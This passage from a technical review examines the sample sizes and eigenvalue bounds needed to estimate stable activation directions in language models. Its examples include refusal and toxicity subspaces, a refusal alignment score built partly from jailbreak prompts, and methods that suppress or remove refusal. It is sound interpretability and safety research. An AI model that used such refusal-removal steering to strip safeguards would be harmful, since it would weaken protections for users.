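With 200 pairs, there is no guarantee, and the estimated first component would in fact be almost perpendicular to the true one. With more pairs, the typical error is about half the guaranteed upper limit, and about 7,600 pairs are enough for the sine of the angle between the estimated and true components to be typically 0.2.

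### Mean difference against singular vector

The same formula applies to the first uncentred singular vector when each difference is $\Delta$ plus equal noise in $m$ directions. In terms of the noise ratio, it becomes

$$\cos^2\theta \approx \frac{1-R^2/(nm)}{1+R/n}.$$

Without the term $R^2/(nm)$, this is exactly the squared cosine of the mean difference. The extra term reflects the accuracy lost by ignoring the labels. The mean difference relies on every difference containing $+\Delta$, while the singular vector would be the same if half of them contained $-\Delta$. The loss is negligible for a clean behaviour and total for a noisy one, as an example with 100 pairs and 30 noise directions shows.

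| Noise ratio $R$ | Cosine of the mean difference | Cosine of the singular vector |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| 24 | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| 99 | 0.71 | chance level |

Under equal noise, the singular vector has no advantage over the mean difference for estimating a single direction. Singular vectors are useful for finding further dimensions, which usually have smaller eigenvalues and narrower eigengaps than the first.

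### Real activations do not have equal noise

Subedi, Shen and Zhao (2026) checked the spiked model against real activations in *When Does Subspace Direction Matter for LoRA?* They study LoRA, a fine-tuning method that trains small added matrices and leaves the model's own weights fixed, and they use principal components of activations to choose where training starts. They computed these components from BERT's activations at its classification token on 64 labelled texts. The top eight of 768 components held 38 percent of the variance for news articles and 46 percent for film reviews. The remaining eigenvalues declined smoothly, with no point where signal ended and noise of equal variance in every direction began.

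The small sample inflates those percentages, since 64 texts give at most 63 components with nonzero variance. If the data were only noise, equal in all 768 directions, the top eight components would still hold about 18 percent of the sample variance. The measured share is more than twice that, so equal noise alone does not explain it.

The consequences run in both directions. A smooth decline leaves many small gaps, so the individual components after the first few are hard to pin down. But if most of the noise directions are weak, they disturb the top component less than the spiked model predicts. The classical large-sample formula for Gaussian data adds up the contributions:

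$$\sin^2\theta \approx \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j\ge 2}\frac{\lambda_1\lambda_j}{(\lambda_1-\lambda_j)^2}.$$

When the top eigenvalue is 1, a competing eigenvalue of 0.9 adds 90 to the sum, one of 0.6 adds 3.75, and one of 0.05 adds 0.06. Suppose the earlier example, with an effective rank of 50 and a gap of 0.4, has a single competing eigenvalue of 0.6 and the remaining variance is spread evenly over about 4,000 weak directions. Reaching a typical sine of 0.2 then takes about 1,300 pairs, compared with 7,600 under equal noise and 31,000 for a guarantee. The effective rank and eigengap are enough for a worst-case bound, but they are the same in all three calculations, so a realistic prediction requires the full list of eigenvalues.

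Subedi and colleagues also measured the estimation error directly by comparing components computed from small samples of texts with a reference subspace from the full training set. The estimates were stable when there were few dimensions per text and got worse quickly at around ten dimensions per text, or roughly 77 texts for BERT. The same ratio would mean about 410 prompts for a model with 4,096 dimensions, but there is little reason to expect it to carry over because, as Subedi and colleagues note, the point at which estimates get worse depends on the eigenvalues.

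A precise estimate of the top components can still miss the behaviour. In BERT, the top eight components captured up to 84 percent of the squared differences between class means, compared with the 1 percent expected of eight random directions, but the share varied by task. In *Learning to Steer, Steering to See* (2026), by contrast, the effective steering vectors obtained by training lay mostly outside the high-variance subspace. Both results can hold, because the topic of a text may account for much of the variance in activations while a behaviour accounts for little. More prompts would then make the estimate of the high-variance subspace more precise but no closer to the behaviour.

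### Refinements from 2025 and 2026

Recent work has tried to make the bounds less demanding. The classical theorem needs a very wide gap for a precise guarantee. By the calculation of Tran and Vu (2025), in *Davis-Kahan Theorem Under a Moderate Gap Condition*, a sine of 0.01 requires a gap about 157 times the size of the error. Their own theorem covers gaps between four times the error and a quarter of the last eigenvalue kept:

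$$\|\sin\Theta\|_{\text{op}} \le 24\left(\frac{\|E\|_{\text{op}}}{\lambda_k}\log\frac{6\lambda_1}{\delta}+\frac{q^2x}{\delta}\right).$$

Here $\delta$ is the eigengap, $q$ is the number of eigenvalues above about half of $\lambda_k$, and $x$ is the largest entry of the error between any two of the corresponding eigenvectors. This bound divides the full error by the eigenvalue and only $x$ by the gap. For random errors, $x$ is usually much smaller than the full error. Sampling error between two particular directions is about $\lambda_1/\sqrt n$, without the factor $\sqrt r$ that enlarges the full error.

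The idea explains why near-ties are less harmful in practice than the classical bound suggests, but the constant of 24 makes the theorem useless for prompt sets. For the first component, the first term of the theorem's bound is already larger than Yu and colleagues' bound unless the gap is below about 1.4 percent of the top eigenvalue. The theorem also requires the error to be at most a quarter of the gap. Meeting that requirement at such a small gap takes more than four million prompts, assuming an effective rank of 50 and the other constants set to one.

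*A Subsampled Davis-Kahan Bound for Large-Scale Eigenspace Estimation* (Qing, 2026) addresses the time needed to compute eigenvectors of a huge matrix. The method keeps each column of the estimated matrix with probability $\alpha$ and uses the singular vectors of what remains. The columns of a covariance matrix correspond to coordinates of the activation, not to prompts, although the bound grows as $1/\sqrt\alpha$, which resembles the effect of having fewer prompts. The original sampling error stays in the bound, so subsampling saves computation without reducing the number of prompts needed. The theorem also assumes that the noise-free matrix has exactly low rank, an assumption that the smooth decline in BERT's eigenvalues contradicts.

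More practically, Rajput (2026), in *When Can We Trust the Matching Principle?*, estimates the ratio of error to eigengap and relies on a subspace only if this ratio is small. The Davis–Kahan bound gives no information when the ratio is 1/2 or more. The ratio had correlations of 0.69 to 0.92 with the actual subspace error on two image datasets and one dataset of motion-sensor recordings, partly because both quantities shrink as the sample grows.

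Rajput's first error estimate used the full number of dimensions and was so large that the method would never have trusted any subspace in the real data. The working version uses either an error based on a lower assumed dimension or the difference between covariance matrices from two separate samples, whichever is smaller. If the samples are halves of the data, that difference is about twice the error of the full estimate, which makes it conservative. The thresholds for real data are much looser. The method fully trusts a subspace at a ratio of up to 1 and fully rejects it only from 8, so the theorem does not support most of its decisions.

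The sensor data show why a small ratio is not enough. In all six settings, a classifier did worse with the estimated subspace removed than with it left in. Rajput attributes this to an unreliable estimate but also reports that the unwanted directions overlapped with the ones the classifier needed, so removing even a perfectly estimated subspace could have done the same harm.

All these bounds refer to the population gap, which nobody observes. Miao and colleagues show how to use the observed gap $\hat\delta$ between singular values instead. If the error is at most $\varepsilon$, the true gap is at least $\hat\delta-2\varepsilon$, and whenever $\hat\delta>4\varepsilon$,

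$$\|\sin\Theta\|_{\text{op}} \le \frac{2\varepsilon}{\hat\delta-2\varepsilon}.$$

For instance, if the observed gap is 0.5 and the error is at most 0.1, the true gap is at least 0.3 and the sine of the angle is at most 0.67. So an observed gap that looks large can still allow an angle of 42 degrees. The same calculation works for covariance matrices, with eigenvalues in place of singular values.

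### Bounds for language model activations

Few papers apply these theorems to language models, and they mostly use them to justify a method, not to put a number on its error. Alvarez and Baheri (2026), in *Where Does Reasoning Break?*, look for the step at which a model's reasoning first goes wrong. They compare activations from correct steps with activations from first errors and take the top eigenvectors of

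$$(\mu_1-\mu_0)(\mu_1-\mu_0)^\top + C_1-\alpha C_0,$$

where $\mu_1$ and $C_1$ are the mean and covariance for first errors, $\mu_0$ and $C_0$ are those for correct steps, and $\alpha$ sets how strongly to suppress ordinary variation. The first term keeps the mean difference in the matrix, so this method avoids the problem with centring.

Alvarez and Baheri's stability result is the Davis–Kahan bound with the factor of 2. They give a rate of roughly $\sqrt{d/n}$ for the error, where $d$ is the width of the model and $n$ is the number of examples in the smaller class. If the constants are one and the width is 4,096, that rate falls below 1 only with more than 4,096 examples of first errors. They point out that the effective dimension is often much smaller than the width. The bound is useful only if that dimension and the eigengap have been measured.

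*Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) uses the same two steps, a covariance bound followed by Davis–Kahan, to derive the number of samples needed to recover a feature's subspace. Sparse autoencoders are networks that break activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at once. *Neural FOXP2* (2026), which steers models towards particular languages, sets the number of dimensions using both a threshold on the ratio of neighbouring singular values and stability under resampling.

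## How many dimensions to keep in a refusal subspace

Some researchers fix the number of dimensions in a refusal subspace. *EmoRSS* (2026), a method for reducing refusals provoked by emotional wording, uses a 32-dimensional subspace built from sparse autoencoder features. Wang and colleagues instead looked for the smallest subspace that controls refusal.

### Steering dimensionality

Wang and colleagues define the steering dimensionality of a behaviour as the smallest number of dimensions that can reliably both induce and suppress it. Their score $S(k)$ for a $k$-dimensional subspace is the share of replies that change as intended and remain coherent. They compute one score for adding directions from the subspace and another for removing the subspace. At the sufficient dimension $t$, both scores should satisfy

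$$S(k+1)\ge S(k)\ \text{ for } k<t, \qquad S(k)\approx S(t)\ \text{ for } k\ge t .$$

A subspace that never works would also meet these conditions, because a score that stays near zero is flat. The requirement of reliable control excludes such a subspace, but Wang and colleagues set no numerical threshold for reliable control.

One study examined two kinds of refusal in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, with 200 contrast pairs for each kind. For refusal triggered by safety training, the study compared harmful with harmless queries. For refusal in general contexts, it used harmless questions and compared the activations after a refusal with those after a helpful answer.

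They built subspaces of 1, 2, 3 and 5 dimensions from each set, using principal component analysis, uncentred singular vectors and K-means. K-means sorts the paired differences into $k$ clusters and uses each cluster's average as a direction, so with one cluster the direction is the difference in means.

One dimension was enough for safety-triggered refusal in both models, and further dimensions added little. All three methods gave effective control in Qwen, but only K-means and singular vectors did in Llama. Centring, which removes the mean difference, could be why the third method was not effective in Llama.

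Even a five-dimensional subspace did not work for refusal in general contexts. In Llama, the score for inducing refusal levelled off at about three dimensions with K-means, but removing the subspace did little to suppress refusal. In Qwen, removing the subspace changed the behaviour but also made many replies incoherent.

The positive result is stronger evidence than the negative one. A single direction that works shows that one dimension can be enough, at least for the prompts tested. The failures cover only the five-dimensional subspaces that three methods found from one set of pairs, so another five-dimensional subspace might still work. The general contrast also compares activations at the end of whole replies, which differ in content and length as well as in refusal. The failures could therefore be due to a poor contrast rather than a behaviour with many dimensions.

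### Why a plateau does not make the extra dimensions repeatable

If one direction already controls refusal, adding four random directions would probably leave the score for inducing refusal unchanged. A plateau from one to five dimensions is therefore what we would expect if the last four were noise. Wang and colleagues did not test whether those four would recur with 200 new pairs.

Extra dimensions also tend to be harder to estimate. If K-means splits 200 pairs into five clusters, each direction is the average of only about 40 pairs. All five averages contain the shared mean difference, so the additional dimensions come from the smaller differences between clusters, which noise affects more.

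The plateau is only approximate, because Wang and colleagues scored three replies to each of 50 queries per setting. At a score of 90 percent, the standard error ranges from 2.4 percentage points if the three replies to a query are independent to 4.2 points if they always agree. A second dimension that improved control by three points could easily go unnoticed.

The safety contrast pairs harmful queries with harmless ones arbitrarily, so a researcher could shuffle the pairs and recompute the subspace without collecting new prompts. The mean difference would stay exactly the same, but the singular vectors and principal components would change. Any dimension that disappears after the shuffle is an artefact of the pairing.

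### Refusal as several directions

Other researchers describe refusal as multi-dimensional. In *The Hidden Dimensions of LLM Alignment*, Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025) compared a Llama 3 8B model before and after further safety training. They fitted a linear map from the old activations to the new ones, subtracted the identity matrix to isolate the change, and computed the singular vectors of the result. The vector with the largest singular value predicted refusal in later layers. Vectors with smaller singular values tracked features such as hypothetical framing and role-play.

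The number of directions needed to explain a given share of the change varied by layer. After supervised fine-tuning, one direction was enough in each of the first ten layers, and the number peaked around layer 20. The best predictor of refusal was also chosen at each layer from the first 100 components. Its accuracy came close to that of a conventional refusal direction, although the two were nearly perpendicular. Some of that accuracy comes from choosing the best of 100 components.

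These findings are compatible with a steering dimensionality of one, because many directions can carry information about refusal even if one is enough to control it. The number of dimensions needed may also depend on the model and the type of request. Winninger (2026), in *Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP*, found that one direction was enough to control refusal in smaller models but not in larger reasoning models, and that eigenvalues did not clearly track effects on behaviour. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) reports that explaining 80 percent of the variance takes substantially more principal components for mistaken refusals of harmless requests than for refusals of harmful ones.

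### How the choice of rank affects stability

Suppose a covariance matrix has eigenvalues 10, 3.0, 2.9 and 1, with the rest no larger than 1, and its estimate has an error of 0.5 in operator norm. The Davis–Kahan bound on the sine of the largest angle between the true and estimated subspaces is twice the error divided by the eigengap, or 1 divided by the eigengap in this case.

| Rank kept | Eigengap | Bound on the sine | Largest possible angle |
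|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 0.14 | 8° |
| 2 | 0.1 | none | 90° |
| 3 | 1.9 | 0.53 | 32° |

The same prompts therefore determine the rank-1 subspace well and the rank-3 subspace moderately well, but they do not reliably determine the rank-2 subspace. An error that lowers the second eigenvalue by 0.1 and raises the third by 0.1 would swap their order, which turns the second direction by 90 degrees.

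The plane spanned by the second and third components is much more stable than either component alone. The nearest other eigenvalue is 1.9 away from theirs, so the bound on the plane's largest angle is also 32 degrees. A researcher should therefore keep both components of this near-tied pair or neither.

An error of 0.5 is optimistic for a typical prompt set. If many weaker directions bring the effective rank to 10, and the constants in Koltchinskii and Lounici's result are 1, reaching that error takes about 4,000 pairs. With 200 pairs, the error would be about 2.2, which would raise the bound for rank 1 to 40 degrees and leave no guarantee for rank 3.

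### Comparing subspaces of different rank

Two prompt sets may lead to subspaces of different rank. Chandak and Yun (2026), in *Cross-Subspace Alignment and Dimension Selection*, measure the difference with the chordal distance. For subspaces of dimensions $p$ and $q$ with orthonormal bases $U$ and $V$, its square is

$$\ell^2 = p+q-2\|U^\top V\|_F^2 = |p-q| + 2\sum_j \sin^2\theta_j ,$$

where the $\theta_j$ are the principal angles, one for each dimension of the smaller subspace. The term $|p-q|$ is a penalty for the mismatch, and no amount of agreement removes it.

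The penalty for unequal dimensions can make the raw distance larger for a line that lies entirely within a subspace than for two perpendicular lines. A line inside a five-dimensional subspace has a squared distance of 4 from it, although the angle between them is zero, while two perpendicular lines have a squared distance of only 2.

The problem remains after rescaling. *A Hierarchical Validity-Audit Framework for Neural Mass Models in Simulation-Based Inference* (2026), a paper on brain models, uses the overlap $2\|U^\top V\|_F^2/(p+q)$, which runs from 0 to 1. This overlap is only 0.33 for the line inside the five-dimensional subspace.

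It is clearer to give the two ranks and, separately, the share of the smaller subspace that lies inside the larger one, $\|U^\top V\|_F^2/\min(p,q)$. This share is 1 for the nested line. It also needs to be compared with the share expected by chance, because a larger subspace contains more of a random direction on average. In 4,096 dimensions, the share expected by chance is 0.1 percent when the larger subspace has 5 dimensions and 0.8 percent when it has 32.

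Chandak and Yun also extended the Davis–Kahan theorem to unequal ranks. Compare the top $q$ estimated components with the top $p$ population components, where $p \ge q$, and let $\|E\|_{\text{op}}$ be the covariance error. Then

$$\ell^2-(p-q) \le \frac{8q\,\|E\|_{\text{op}}^2}{(\lambda_q-\lambda_{p+1})^2}.$$

For the estimated rank-2 subspace and the population rank-3 subspace in the example, the relevant gap is $3.0-1=2$ and the right-hand side is 1. The left-hand side is twice the squared length outside the larger subspace, so that squared length is at most 0.5 out of a total of 2. At least three quarters of the estimated plane therefore lies within the three population components. Its second direction may be arbitrary within the near-tied pair, but not in the whole activation space.

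Stability scores that average over dimensions can hide the loss of one. *Neural FOXP2* computes its score by resampling the data and subtracting the average sine of the principal angles from 1. If four of five directions recur perfectly and the fifth is perpendicular to its earlier version, the score is still 0.8. Reporting the largest angle as well would reveal the loss.

### Gaps, variance thresholds and stable rank

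Common rules disagree even on the simple example. The table ignores any variance beyond the four listed eigenvalues.

| Rule | Rank chosen |
|---|---|
| Largest eigengap | 1 |
| At least 75 percent of the variance | 2 |
| At least 80 percent of the variance | 3 |
| Stable rank (1.69), rounded | 2 |

Choosing the number of dimensions by the largest eigengap gives the subspace with the best Davis–Kahan guarantee, but it may leave out weaker directions that matter for behaviour. It also requires a visible gap. When Chandak and Yun simulated 100 samples in 1,000 dimensions with 15 true signal directions, the eigenvalue plot had no clear break.

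A variance threshold counts noise as well as signal. With 200 pairs of pure noise that has equal variance in 4,096 directions, it takes roughly 145 components to reach 80 percent of the sample variance. With 400 pairs, it takes roughly 275. Researchers can check for this by varying the sample size. *In-Context Learning Operates as Concept Subspace Learning* (2026) does this with a 98 percent threshold and reports a rank that stays around 60 to 70. This is evidence against pure noise, but the dimensions themselves could still change from sample to sample.

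Stable rank applies the effective-rank formula to any matrix, without centring it first:

$$\operatorname{sr}(M) = \frac{\|M\|_F^2}{\|M\|_{\text{op}}^2}.$$

Stable rank measures how concentrated the eigenvalues are in the largest one, and was not designed to set how many dimensions to keep. For example, the eigenvalues 10 and 6.9 have the same stable rank as 10, 3.0, 2.9 and 1, although a researcher would cut the two lists in different places.

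*Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (Labunets, 2026) uses stable rank to explain why refusal is concentrated in so few dimensions. Many refusals in training data begin with the same words, so training pushes activations in similar directions. Labunets represents these openings as a matrix with one row per example and a single 1 in each row, marking the first token. The matrix's stable rank is 1 divided by the share of examples that begin with the most common token. If 80 percent of refusals begin with the same token, the stable rank is 1.25, and if refusals are split evenly among ten first tokens, it is 10. In experiments on OLMo 2 1B, a small open model, more varied openings were associated with higher stable ranks in the activations.

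Labunets subtracts the average harmless activation from each harmful one, so the resulting matrix still contains the mean difference. If the mean difference dominates, the stable rank is about 1 plus the variance of the harmful activations divided by the squared length of the mean difference. With Gemma's noise ratio of 2.7 and equal variances in both groups, the stable rank would be about 2.35. A low stable rank can therefore come from a strong mean difference, even if the variation around it has many dimensions.

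### Shuffled labels

A permutation null estimates how large an eigenvalue could become by chance. Wei, Chen and colleagues (2026) used one in *Weak Labels Suffice to Read Out Event Response Patterns* to find directions that track events such as violence in videos. They compared activation variance in videos with and without events, then shuffled the video labels 20 times and repeated the whole analysis, including the selection of neurons. In three models, the largest real eigenvalue was 22 to 42 times the largest from any shuffle, and only the leading eigenvalues exceeded that shuffled maximum.

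Repeating the selection step in each shuffle matters because choosing neurons because they differ between groups inflates the eigenvalues even when the labels are random. Twenty shuffles are enough for effects this large but not for borderline components, since the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or about 0.05.

To run the same test on prompt pairs, the researcher has to pool the prompts and divide them into two new groups, rather than swap the labels within each pair. Swapping only reverses the sign of the pair's difference, which leaves the uncentred singular values unchanged, so no component could exceed the null.

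Even if a permutation test is done correctly, a direction that tracks prompt length or writing style would pass it if the two groups of prompts differed in that respect. The test also assesses only the size of an eigenvalue, which can be far above chance even when its direction is unstable because another eigenvalue is nearly equal.

### Agreement between halves

Chandak and Yun choose the rank by testing which directions recur. They split the samples at random into two equal halves and take the top $D$ components of the first half as a reference. For the $j$th component of the second half, $q_j$ is the share of its squared length inside the reference subspace. They then choose the $k$ that minimises

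$$L(k) = D + \sum_{j=1}^{k}\left(1-\eta-2q_j\right),$$

where $\eta$ sets how much overlap a new dimension needs. At $\eta=0$, a component lowers the total only if more than half of it recurs.

Splitting the prompts makes weaker components harder to detect because each half contains fewer prompts. For 200 prompts in 4,096 dimensions with equal noise in every dimension, a component is detectable in the full sample if its extra variance is more than 4.5 times the noise variance. In each half, the threshold rises to 6.4 times.

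Chandak and Yun compared the split method with three that use all the data at once. One fits a noise distribution to the bulk of the eigenvalues and keeps those above it. Hard thresholding applies a cutoff designed for reconstructing a matrix from noisy data. Parallel analysis keeps components larger than pure noise would produce. The table gives the percentage of simulations in which each method found the correct rank, with 1,000 samples in 1,000 dimensions. The split method's figures are for a version that uses a related distance, which did at least as well in these settings.

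| Data | Split halves | Fitted noise distribution | Hard thresholding | Parallel analysis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four strong signals, Gaussian noise | 100 | 100 | 100 | 78 |
| Four strong signals, rare large noise values | 98 | 0 | 56 | 93 |
| Four weak signals, Gaussian noise | 91 | 100 | 0 | 83 |
| No signal, Gaussian noise | 99 | 100 | 100 | 90 |
| No signal, rare and even larger noise values | 92 | 0 | 0 | 94 |

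Splitting the prompts into halves helps most against isolated large values, because a large value in one half rarely has a counterpart in the other. In language model activations, however, the large coordinates tend to be the same from prompt to prompt, so they would appear in both halves even if they had nothing to do with refusal. Rescaling the coordinates first would reduce this risk.

The setting of $\eta$ also determines how much overlap counts as agreement. Chandak and Yun chose it so that Gaussian noise would produce a false detection only 0.5 percent of the time. With 1,000 dimensions and $D=20$, their choice lowers the required overlap from 50 percent to about 4 percent, compared with 2 percent expected by chance. That threshold is suitable for detecting a weak signal, but a researcher who needs another prompt set to give the same direction should require much more overlap.

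The result can also depend on how the samples are split. *Beyond Prediction Accuracy* (2026), which compares models with brain recordings, averages the projection matrices from many splits and takes the top eigenvectors of the average. When some of the eigenvalues are nearly equal, the individual directions for those eigenvalues are again undetermined.

### ProFS and the toxicity subspace

Uppaal, Dey and colleagues (2025), in *Model Editing as a Robust and Denoised Variant of DPO*, also had to choose how many directions to keep, in their case for toxic language. Their method, ProFS, subtracts the activations of non-toxic sentences from those of matched toxic ones, removes the component along the average non-toxic activation, and computes the singular vectors of the resulting differences. It then edits the model's weights to remove the top $k$ directions. Most of the tests used GPT-2 medium,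 a small model from 2019.

Without editing, the model's toxicity score was 48.0 percent. Uppaal and colleagues repeated the edit three times at each sample size, with different random pairs.

| Pairs | Toxicity after editing | Standard deviation across runs |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 40.7 | 4.1 |
| 10 | 42.6 | 6.8 |
| 20 | 38.7 | 4.7 |
| 50 | 30.6 | 3.5 |
| 100 | 28.6 | 3.3 |
| 500 | 26.8 | 0.9 |
| 1,000 | 26.6 | 0.7 |

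Using 50 pairs gave most of the improvement, but results varied several times as much between runs with 50 pairs as with 500. By comparison, DPO, a common way to fine-tune on preference pairs, left toxicity at 47.4 percent with 50 pairs and 37.6 percent with 500.

The subspaces also seemed stable. Uppaal and colleagues compared subspaces estimated from 50 and 500 pairs with a reference subspace from another run of 500 pairs, and found very high overlap in every layer shown. The pairs were drawn from a pool of more than 24,000, so shared examples can't explain this overlap. But the measure they used, the square root of the average squared cosine, is lenient. Two-dimensional subspaces that matched in one dimension and were orthogonal in the other would still have an overlap of 0.71.

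To choose $k$, they first used ScreeNot, an algorithm that finds the cutoff with the smallest error in reconstructing a matrix. With 50 pairs and an upper limit of 10, it mostly selected 2 or 3 dimensions per layer, and sometimes 4 or 5. They then used cross-validation and chose 2 for GPT-2 medium and 10 for the four larger models. They point out that ScreeNot isn't designed to reduce toxicity. The final choice of 10 also equals the limit they set for ScreeNot, so more dimensions might have worked better.

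The words associated with each singular vector support the choice of 2 dimensions for GPT-2. At layer 14, the first two vectors matched toxic words and the next two matched general topics. A second sample of 500 pairs gave the same pattern.

Uppaal and colleagues warn that editing is highly sensitive to which singular vectors are removed. When they skipped the step that protects the average non-toxic activation, the model's perplexity, a measure of how poorly it predicts ordinary text, rose from 32.5 to 94.9. Removing an extra dimension can therefore seriously damage the model, even when toxicity keeps falling.

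They also swapped the toxic and non-toxic labels in half of the pairs, and toxicity after editing rose only from 26.8 to 28.2 percent. This shows that the method is robust to labelling errors, as they claim, but also that the singular vectors capture whatever differs most within the pairs, whether or not that is toxicity.

How to choose the rank remains an open question in newer methods. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) computes its steering directions without training but requires the user to choose the rank.

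## Eleven prompts per class and the choice of layer

Besides the rank, a researcher has to choose the layer and token position at which to estimate a direction. Both affect how much the estimate varies with the choice of prompts. Choosing them by their results on a few prompts adds further error.

### How the refusal alignment score uses its prompts

Huang and colleagues' refusal alignment score uses 11 safe prompts, 11 unsafe prompts and 11 jailbreak prompts, which wrap the unsafe requests in a pretext such as role-play. This is one of the smallest prompt sets in this research. The direction at each layer is the difference between the officially released model's mean activations on the unsafe and safe prompts.

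To score a modified version of the model, they take the cosine between each prompt's activation and the direction. They average it over a window of layers, separately for the unsafe and the jailbreak prompts, and then average the two results. The drop from the official model's value, rescaled using models whose behaviour they had already tested, gives a number $d$, and the final score is

$$\text{RAS} = \frac{100}{1+e^{5(d-0.75)}} .$$

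The safe prompts serve only to build the direction and help choose the window. On 18 models not used in the setup, the score correlated at 0.934 with the share of harmful requests that the models did not comply with. It ranked 83 percent of model pairs correctly.

### Five prompt sets

Huang and colleagues then wrote four more prompt sets of the same size and computed a direction from each of the five sets in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Averaged over layers 22 to 30, the cosines between directions from different sets had a mean of 0.939 and ranged from 0.888 to 0.974. The mean corresponds to an angle of 20 degrees and the lowest value to 27.

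This agreement is better than expected from Gemma's noise ratio of 2.7, which would give two estimates from 11 prompts per class a cosine of only 0.80. The observed mean implies a noise ratio $R$ of about 0.7. The safe and unsafe prompts have similar sentence structures, which removes some of the variance. The five sets may also resemble each other more than random samples would, because someone who writes eleven harmful requests tends to spread them over different kinds of harm.

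They also scored each prompt set with the directions from the other four.

| Scoring prompts | Direction from the same set | Direction from another set |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 0.351 | 0.334 |
| Jailbreak | 0.246 | 0.240 |
| Both combined | 0.298 | 0.287 |

Sampling error would produce a small advantage like this for the same set, because a direction includes the average error of the prompts used to estimate it. For a difference in means, reusing those prompts multiplies the gap between the two classes by $1+R/n$, or about 1.065 here. The gap between unsafe and safe prompts was about 0.75, so reuse should widen it by about 0.05. Half of that increase comes from the unsafe prompts, so the expected advantage is about 0.02, compared with a measured 0.016.

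The test of the layer window was weaker. Huang and colleagues plotted the separation between safe and unsafe prompts at every layer for each prompt set, and it was high in layers 22 to 30 every time. But they kept the window fixed, so the test does not show how a different one would change the scores. For the plots, they also built and judged each direction on the same prompts, which exaggerates the separation.

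### More prompts for scoring, but the same direction

The last robustness test used pools of 200 safe, 200 unsafe and 200 jailbreak prompts. Huang and colleagues drew between 1 and 100 prompts at random from each pool, 1,000 times per sample size, and recorded the average alignment. They kept the direction from the original 11 prompts per class throughout. The test therefore measures the sampling error of the score, but not how the direction would change with more prompts.

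| Pool | Average alignment | Standard deviation, 1 prompt | Standard deviation, 11 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | −0.383 | 0.053 | 0.015 |
| Unsafe | 0.370 | 0.062 | 0.018 |
| Jailbreak | 0.229 | 0.147 | 0.042 |

The standard deviations are roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the number of prompts, as expected for random samples. For 11 prompts of each kind, the combined value has a standard deviation of 0.02 to 0.03, depending on how strongly the unsafe and jailbreak errors are correlated. Where the scoring curve for Llama is steepest, an error of that size in the drop would move the final score by roughly 7 to 10 points. The actual effect is probably smaller, because the official and modified models receive the same prompts, so part of the error cancels.

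In the main results, the original 11 unsafe prompts have an average alignment of 0.283 in the official Llama model. The pool of 200 averages 0.370 with the same direction and layers. The original set is almost five standard deviations below the mean for random draws of 11 from the pool, even though reusing the prompts should have raised its value. Unless some setting changed between the experiments, the original prompts differ in kind from those in the pool, and the sampling error leaves out most of the uncertainty. Huang and colleagues did not recompute the scores of the 18 models with another prompt set.

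### Eleven examples of something noisier

Eleven examples per class would be far too few for many other properties. In *From Stories to Features*, Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues (2026) had language models write 1,000 pairs of matched stories for each of 1,036 contrasts, such as honesty and deception. They averaged activations over each story's tokens and compared directions estimated from separate samples of stories. The table gives the range of medians across three models, with the noise ratio each implies.

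| Stories per side | How they drew the stories | Cosine between two directions | Implied $R$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | each side separately | 0.39 to 0.47 | 9 to 13 |
| 128 | each side separately | 0.91 to 0.93 | 10 to 13 |
| 250 | in matched pairs | 0.988 to 0.990 | 2.5 to 3.0 |
| 500 | in matched pairs | 0.994 to 0.995 | 2.5 to 3.0 |

The noise ratio from 8 stories agrees with the one from 128, so the error falls with sample size as the formula predicts. This could not be tested with the Gemma data. Keeping matched stories together seems to cut the noise ratio to about a quarter, which helps as much as collecting four times as many stories.

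At a noise ratio of 11, two directions each estimated from 11 unmatched stories per side would have a cosine of about 0.5. This disagreement would be hard to detect from classification performance, because the median AUC on new stories was already 0.81 to 0.93 with 8 stories per side.

### Resampling moral concepts at every layer

Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, measured the stability of directions at each layer for six moral concepts, including care, fairness and loyalty. The model was OLMo-2 1B, an open model with 16 layers and a width of 2,048. For each concept, Reblitz-Richardson trained a linear classifier to distinguish 32 moral sentences from 32 matched neutral ones and used its weight vector as the direction.

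Reblitz-Richardson then drew 32 pairs with replacement from the original 32, retrained the classifier and took the cosine between the new direction and the original one. Repeating this 200 times for each concept and layer gave mean cosines of 0.74 to 0.80 in layers 0 to 5 and above 0.80 in layers 6 to 15. The one exception in the later layers was respect for authority, at 0.792 in layer 8. (Each resample reuses many of the original pairs, so a cosine of 0.80 does not mean that 32 new pairs would agree as well.)

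Classification accuracy gave no warning of this exception. The authority classifier labelled every test sentence correctly in all 16 layers.

Stability also depended on the concept. The cosine passed 0.80 in 13 layers for sanctity and in 10 for care. In the 7-billion-parameter version, it passed 0.80 for 110 of the 192 combinations of concept and layer and was between 0.72 and 0.80 for the rest. This larger model, which is twice as wide, was therefore not clearly more or less stable.

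### Why stability changes with depth

For a difference in means, the expected error at a layer depends on that layer's noise ratio, $R_\ell = S_\ell/\|\Delta_\ell\|^2$. Activations usually grow longer from layer to layer, but multiplying every activation by the same factor leaves the ratio unchanged. The ratio falls only when the mean difference grows faster than the spread around it. In this invented example, the last layer has the longest mean difference but not the most stable direction.

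| Layer | $\|\Delta\|$ | $S$ | $R$ | Cosine between two estimates, 11 prompts per class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 1 | 12 | 12 | 0.48 |
| Middle | 6 | 72 | 2 | 0.85 |
| Late | 15 | 900 | 4 | 0.73 |

Early layers mostly represent individual words, so activations averaged over a sentence vary with its vocabulary. The last token before a reply usually belongs to the fixed chat format, so its activation before the first layer is the same for every prompt, and both $\Delta$ and $S$ are zero. A direction can be estimated at this token only after later layers bring in information from the rest of the prompt.

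The effective rank determines how much the result varies between samples of the same size. Suppose two layers both have $R=4$, but the noise is spread equally over 50 directions in the first layer and over 5 in the second. With 32 prompts per class, the cosine to the population direction averages about 0.94 in both layers. Its standard deviation is about 0.01 in the first layer and about 0.03 in the second, so a single resample is a less reliable guide in the second layer.

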